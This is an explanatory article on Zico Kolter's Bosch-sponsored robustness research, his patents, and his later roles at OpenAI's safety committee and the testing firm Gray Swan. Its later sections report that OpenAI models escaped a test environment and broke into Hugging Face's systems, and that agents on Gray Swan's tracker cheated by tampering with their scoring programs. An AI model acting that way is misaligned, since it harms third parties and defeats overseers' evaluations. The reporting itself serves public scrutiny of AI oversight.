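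To avoid most of the loss in accuracy, the researchers concentrated on large injections, which they said usually matter more. They trained a network on a weighted sum of two losses. Ordinary squared error on all the data had a weight of 0.8, and worst-case squared error on injections between 60% and 100% of the maximum amount had a weight of 0.2. Within that upper range, the network's guaranteed mean error was 10.69%, compared with 17.78% for the standard network. Its ordinary error there was about 3%, close to the standard network's 2.7%. Its guarantees were much weaker for small injections, with worst-case error averaging 107% in the lowest fifth of the range, compared with 35% for the fully certified network.

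### What the guarantees cover

These guarantees are averages, so individual readings can have larger errors. The abstract's wording for the upper range, "at most 10.69% relative error under noise," makes this easy to miss. Wong and colleagues used the exact check to find the most damaging noise for each test point, then averaged the resulting errors. Between 0.6 and 0.8 of the maximum, the worst-case error of the network trained for the upper range averaged 11.97%, so some points must have exceeded 10.69%. For the fully certified network, the overall guarantee of 16.51% includes an average of 34.52% in the lowest fifth of the range.

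The proofs also apply only to the 1,000 test points and to noise within the assumed limits. In a running engine, the same calculation could produce a range for the network's output around each new reading, but it could not bound the error, because nobody would know the true amount of fuel. How well the averages apply to new readings depends on whether the test data resemble the conditions in which the engine runs.

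### Can a proof against attackers serve as a specification?

Wong and colleagues accepted that a fuel sensor may never face an attacker, but argued that the proof was still valuable because it can serve as a specification, a statement of how well a part performs under stated conditions. In 2019, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had already described a specification as a relationship that must hold between a network's inputs and outputs, such as upper and lower bounds, and had cited the 2018 paper by Wong and colleagues as one way to train a network to meet it. The engine paper applied this idea to data from an industrial problem.

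The results under random noise are the main argument against certified training. Random noise raised the standard network's error only from 6.61% to 8.76%, still lower than the certified network's error without noise. If real sensor noise resembles the random noise in this test, certified training makes the virtual sensor worse on average. Adding random noise to the training data is simpler and gave the lowest error under such noise, 7.86%.

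The worst case is so much worse because all the errors push the estimate the same way, while random errors mostly cancel out. Suppose a model adds up 100 equally weighted readings, each of which can be off by up to 1%, with every value in that range equally likely. The typical random error in the sum (its standard deviation) is about one seventeenth of the worst case, and independent noise would practically never come close to it.

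But noise in a real sensor may not be independent. A sensor that drifts with temperature or age can be off in the same direction for a whole series of readings. A certificate covers this and every other pattern of errors, as long as each error stays within the limit, so engineers don't have to predict which patterns will occur. Wong and colleagues did not test drift or other correlated errors, so their results leave open whether noise in an engine would ever cause anything like a 45% error, and whether protection against it is worth losing four points of everyday accuracy.

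Wong and colleagues make a stronger case for checking networks than for certified training. The exact check works on any network this small, however it was trained, and an engineer could use it to find that the standard network's worst-case error averages 45.63%. That is useful to know before putting the network into an engine, even if the remedy is a better sensor and not a different network. A usable specification would still need an error limit for individual readings and the share of test points that provably stay within it. Wong and colleagues marked an allowable margin of error in their plots and noted that most points in the upper ranges met it, but this was for readings without added noise, and they did not report how many points would stay within the margin in the worst case.

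Bosch later worked on a perturbation set that fits real noise more closely. In a patent application dating back to December 2020, the company describes training time-series models against disturbances no larger than the noise measured in the training data. According to Prosecution Insights' page on the US application, *Method and Device for Training a Classifier or Regressor*, one version measures noise by its Mahalanobis distance. This distance is √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), where δ is the disturbance and Σ is a matrix describing how errors in the different readings vary together. It is small for patterns the sensor often produces and large for patterns it rarely produces, even if no single reading changes much. According to the application, this makes a model more robust to noise without the accuracy loss that other perturbation sets cause. If so, it answers much of the objection about random noise.

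### Patents and products

The same application is the closest link between the engine paper and Bosch's patents. One claim covers a system that dispenses liquid through a valve, where the model estimates the amount dispensed from a series of pressure readings. Another covers training for certifiable robustness. The patent database Trea lists Frank Schmidt on the application. The US patent office rejected the application in a first, non-final decision, partly because the examiner considered the basic method obvious from earlier work.

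There seems to be no public evidence that Bosch used the virtual sensor, the Wasserstein method or the camera sticker research in a product. It may still have done so, since a supplier has little reason to publish what software runs on its engine controllers. Patents can't settle the question, because companies often patent ideas they never use.

Kolter's name is on at least 36 US patents. Patent Leaderboard's *Jeremy Zieg Kolter* page lists 35, granted between November 2021 and August 2025. It links 34 to Bosch and nine to CMU, so at least eight involve both. None of the titles mentions fuel injection, virtual sensors or camera stickers. The listed patent closest to the question of which changes a network should withstand is "Classification robust against multiple perturbation types", a 2022 patent by Wong, Schmidt, Pratyush Maini and Kolter.

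The missing 36th patent belongs to a family that closely resembles the 2018 work. Bosch first filed for it on 30 May 2018, the same month the paper on scaling certified training appeared. According to the European Patent Office's *Method, Apparatus and Computer Program for Generating Robust Automated Learning Systems* (2019), the invention covers training and testing networks and detecting adversarial examples using a second network. The European search report cites Wong and Kolter's 2017 paper as relevant to whether the invention was inventive enough to patent. Bosch still obtained two US patents from the family, in 2022 and 2023. Patent Leaderboard lists Kolter, Wong and Schmidt as Metzen's co-inventors on the second.

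Bosch and CMU jointly own a patent related to randomized smoothing, *Device and method to improve the robustness against ‘adversarial examples’* (2025), which names Cohen, Schmidt and Kolter as inventors. The corresponding European patent, *Device and Method to Improve the Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (European Patent Office, 2022), is about classifying sensor signals. That would fit many Bosch products, but the patent doesn't identify any.

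Bosch has also worked on machine learning for fuel injectors separately from this research. A patent on uspto.report describes a model that estimates when an injector closes, and none of the patent's eight inventors co-wrote the fuel-injection paper. Even if Bosch uses a neural network in its injection systems, that network need not have come from the work with Kolter's group.

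## How far Bosch shaped the lab, and the ties that followed

Bosch wanted AI it could trust in cars and factories, and it paid a university group that worked on that. Wong and Kolter's first method for provable robustness predates the collaboration, so Bosch may have picked a researcher who already studied what it needed, rather than set the Locus Lab's agenda. If the company changed Kolter's interests, the lab's research should have moved toward Bosch's problems after April 2018, and work of no obvious use to Bosch should have dwindled.

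### What the money paid for

*Provable, structured, and efficient methods for robustness of deep networks* (Wong, 2020) lists seven sources of funding for Wong's doctoral research. Five were US government bodies: the Air Force Research Laboratory, DARPA, the Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research. The other two were a Siebel Scholars fellowship and a contract with Bosch. Wong gave no amounts, so Bosch could have paid for a small part of the work or most of it.

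Bosch promised CMU roughly $1.6 million a year, which was a lot for one group. If a doctoral student costs $100,000 a year in stipend, tuition and overheads, which is only a guess, the money would pay for 16 students, close to the number of fellow lab members Wong thanked by name (about 15). Some of the money may have gone to other groups, but the estimate fits Kolter's remark that Bosch funded much of his group's research.

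A sponsor that large can have influence without asking for anything, because a professor has reason to propose projects it will like. The visible signs of influence are that Wong spent time at Bosch in Germany, where Schmidt guided his research, and that Schmidt co-wrote the four joint papers on robustness from 2018 to 2020, though only the one on the engine sensor used data from a Bosch problem. These four papers were picked for their Bosch co-author, so they can't show what share of the lab's output the company affected. A count of the funders and affiliations on all the lab's papers would be a better test, but nobody seems to have published one.

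The thesis shows some of what else Wong was working on. Its three main chapters cover provable defenses, new perturbation sets, and adversarial training without proofs. In the chapter on adversarial training, which he credits largely to his work with a fellow student, Leslie Rice, Wong found that training against a simple attack could protect a network against much stronger ones, and that stopping training early matched nearly all the gains of recent, more complicated methods. These are general results with no particular link to engines or factories. Wong mentions the fuel sensor in the introduction as an example of what provable defenses can do, but doesn't give it a chapter of its own.

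The main evidence for an industrial agenda is the range of uses Bosch named for the collaboration, from automated driving to manufacturing. But the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence lists the research topics as robust deep learning, "fundamentals of Deep Learning" and hybrid modelling, and the second is broad enough to cover almost anything the lab did.

### A prize for learning theory

One of the lab's papers from these years was far removed from Bosch's products. Kolter and his doctoral student Vaishnavh Nagarajan won the Outstanding New Directions Paper Award at NeurIPS 2019 for *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*. They asked why a network that fits its training data also tends to work on new data, and argued that a standard way of answering the question could not succeed.

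The standard approach is to bound the difference between a network's error on new data, L(h), and its error on the training sample S, written L̂ₛ(h). Training picks the network h by looking at S, so the ordinary statistics of random samples don't apply to it directly. Uniform convergence gets around this by proving that, for almost every sample S,

|L(h) − L̂ₛ(h)| ≤ ε for every h in a set H

A bound that holds for every network training might produce also holds for the network it did produce. Many researchers hoped to get a useful ε by making H smaller, since training seems to favor simple networks.

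Nagarajan and Kolter constructed cases in which this fails even when H contains only the networks that training typically produces. In one, the data are points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1, and the network is trained to tell which sphere a point is on. After training, it does well on new points. The researchers then moved every training point to the other sphere and swapped its label. The moved points have the same distribution as a fresh sample, but the network gets nearly all of them wrong. A uniform bound has to cover this combination of network and sample too, so its ε must be close to 1. This makes the bound useless, although the network's error on new data is small.

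Bosch announced the award as an honor for BCAI. The paper is evidence against the idea that Bosch steered the lab only toward product problems, but it doesn't show that the lab was independent of Bosch, since a company can gain prestige and attract recruits by supporting theory. The simplest reading of the evidence is that Bosch chose Kolter for interests he already had and gave his students some new problems, most clearly the engine sensor, without redirecting the lab as a whole.

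### The 2018 debate on dual appointments

In August 2018, less than two months after Kolter's appointment was announced, the computer scientists Ben Recht, David Forsyth and Alexei Efros published an essay against dual appointments, *You Cannot Serve Two Masters*. They were writing about Facebook, which was hiring AI professors to spend about 80% of their time at the company and 20% at their universities. They argued that this would leave students without proper supervision and create conflicts between a professor's duties to the university and to the company. Yann LeCun, then both Facebook's chief AI scientist and a professor at New York University, defended dual appointments. He argued that people and ideas should move between universities and companies, and that Facebook's AI researchers published their work openly.

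The objection about time doesn't fit Kolter well. He called CMU his full-time role, kept supervising doctoral students and later became head of his department. Wong, who had worked with him for more than seven years, thanked him for "always putting my own development and interests first". A student's acknowledgements are not a neutral assessment, but these suggest that Kolter was not an absent professor.

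Conflicting duties are a more serious concern in Kolter's case. A student in his group could depend on funding from a company that also employed their adviser, and Wong was a co-inventor on at least one Bosch patent. This doesn't prove that anyone put Bosch's interests ahead of a student's, but outsiders can't judge how well the university guarded against that without seeing the contract.

LeCun was mostly right about openness, since the group published its main methods, including the one for the engine sensor. Kolter also stayed in academia, although nobody can say whether he would have left without the Bosch arrangement.

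### From engine sensors to language models

In 2023 Kolter's team showed that automated methods could get past the safeguards of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The work continued the lab's research on adversarial examples, but its subject was very different from the uses Bosch had named in 2018. The companies most affected were now AI developers.

Kolter was previously chief data scientist at C3.ai. By August 2024, according to Carnegie Mellon University, he was chief technical adviser to Gray Swan, an AI safety and security startup he had co-founded. That month he joined the board of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. OpenAI said it was adding expertise in AI safety and alignment, and put him on the board's Safety and Security Committee.

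The lab's turn to language models seems to reflect a change in the field more than a change of sponsor. Language models had become widely used but were poorly understood, and many researchers who had never worked with Bosch began studying them in the same years. The turn also suggests that five years of sponsorship had not tied the lab to industrial problems.

### What OpenAI's safety committee can decide

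When Kolter joined the committee, it could only make recommendations, and its members included OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In September 2024 OpenAI took Altman off the committee, made Kolter its chair and gave it the power to oversee safety evaluations of new models and delay their release, as Fortune (2024) reported.

The role gained legal weight in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganized its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation kept control of the company. Under agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the committee became responsible for the company's safety and security but remained a committee of the Foundation's board. It can require changes to reduce a risk, including halting a release. Kolter sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's board, though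 he can attend its meetings as an observer. This is meant to keep the committee's chair free of any duty to the company's investors.

Kolter declined in an interview to say whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*). In May 2026, as a witness in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, he testified that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and that its requests for more information had held up other models. He also said that OpenAI had not resisted. The testimony appears in Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by Encode and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, two groups that have criticized OpenAI's restructuring. The groups welcomed the delays but noted that the dates and reasons remain unknown.

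In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI staff had seen warning signs weeks earlier. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about them, or whether the committee had any part in the decisions that led to the attack. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation, but the critics doubted that it had the means, since its members are part-time directors and there was no public evidence of staff assigned to help them.

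In September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to Kolter's committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, when he left to found the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and he has since evaluated AI models for the US government. Like Kolter, he is a nonvoting observer on the company's board. His appointment therefore seems to meet a condition OpenAI had not yet fulfilled in the state agreements, which require a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board.

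In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the chance of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at about 4% within a year and 15% within three. He did not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He said his decision to join was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

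By that standard, little is known about the committee. Kolter's testimony is the best public evidence that it uses its powers. OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee the right to approve the company's actions, so outsiders can't tell which decisions count as matters of safety and security.

### Gray Swan's tracker

On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan, which Kolter co-founded, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how AI models perform on the company's safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, cheating in 0.8% of runs averaged over 25 scenarios. The model was made by OpenAI, whose safety committee Kolter chairs.

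Gray Swan says it handles such conflicts by paying for the public tests itself and following a written conflict-of-interest policy (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). It also sells private evaluations to AI developers. OpenAI appears to have been a customer, or at least a partner, for some time. A Forbes headline in November 2024 described Gray Swan's hackers as "bulletproofing AI models for companies like OpenAI and Anthropic".

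The published results don't seem simply to favor OpenAI. The seven models that cheated least came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which are rivals. In one test, Google's newest models were among the most resistant to malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. Nvidia is working with Gray Swan on 12 more benchmarks, yet in that test attackers succeeded against an Nvidia model within 15 attempts in 94.3% of cases. Gray Swan also hides the models' names from participants in its public hacking contests, so they can't go easier on a favorite.

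There is no public evidence that Kolter or OpenAI influenced the results, but some doubt remains. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private to keep them out of training data, so outsiders can't repeat the tests exactly and would find it hard to detect a bias in the choice of scenarios. The differences between the top-ranked models are also small compared with the uncertainty. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, but the true rate could plausibly be between 1.2% and 7.8%.

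Kolter's ties to Gray Swan could also affect his work at OpenAI. If Gray Swan earns money from OpenAI, a co-founder with a stake in Gray Swan might be reluctant to upset a customer. He might equally favor more outside testing, because Gray Swan sells it. Either incentive could matter when the committee reviews a model, even if Kolter never acts on it.

It would help to know the size of Kolter's stake, how much OpenAI pays Gray Swan, and whether he steps aside when the committee considers Gray Swan's work, but Faisal gives none of these details. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI has not disclosed the contents of its conflict-of-interest policy. The connection is public, since CMU mentioned Gray Swan when it announced Kolter's appointment to OpenAI's board. But the Foundation's announcement about Christiano went further and said he would recuse himself from OpenAI matters and all model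 evaluations in his government job.

Other evaluators disclose more about their finances. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that 6% of the nonprofit's 2025 revenue came from donations by OpenAI employees and 32% from donations by Anthropic employees, and that it had carried out no paid evaluations. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets a stricter rule that evaluators who work inside AI companies should have no other significant commercial business with those companies. The rule doesn't apply to Gray Swan's tracker, which is not an embedded evaluation, and Gray Swan is not among the four groups named in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its private contracts would become an issue if it wanted to join them.

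Kolter's seat on Qualcomm's board is another overlap. In a May 2026 headline, Fortune described the chipmaker as "powering OpenAI's first push into hardware", which would make him a director of both an OpenAI supplier and OpenAI's parent. The safety committee mainly deals with models, not chips, so the conflict looks less direct. Other directors have such ties too. Not For Private Gain counts a majority of OpenAI's board members as entangled with its business, some because they run companies that are large OpenAI customers.

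### What each company could gain

| Company | Kolter's role | What it could gain | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosch | Employee who directed research it sponsored | Methods, patents, recruits and prestige | Papers and patents, but not the contract |
| Gray Swan | Co-founder and adviser | Testing methods and a name that customers trust | Test results, but not the questions |
| OpenAI | Director and chair of its safety committee | Technical judgment and credibility with regulators | State agreements and testimony, but not the committee's proceedings |

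Bosch's interests were mostly compatible with the lab's. A better proof of robustness would make a good paper for a student and might also be useful in a Bosch product. There is little sign that the company pulled research toward its own problems or restricted what the group could publish, which were the main risks.

Gray Swan is closer to the lab's current research than Bosch was. A new way to attack language models can become both a paper and something the company sells. Unlike a research grant, this gives Kolter a personal financial reason to favor some topics over others. But the lab was working on attacks before he had that incentive, so it wasn't why he first chose the subject.

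Kolter's job at OpenAI is oversight, and his lab's research matters there mainly as the source of his expertise. Bosch stood to gain when his work succeeded, whereas OpenAI can lose money when he does his job well, because a model earns nothing while its release is delayed. OpenAI also benefits from having a respected professor as the committee's chair, whether or not the committee is strict.
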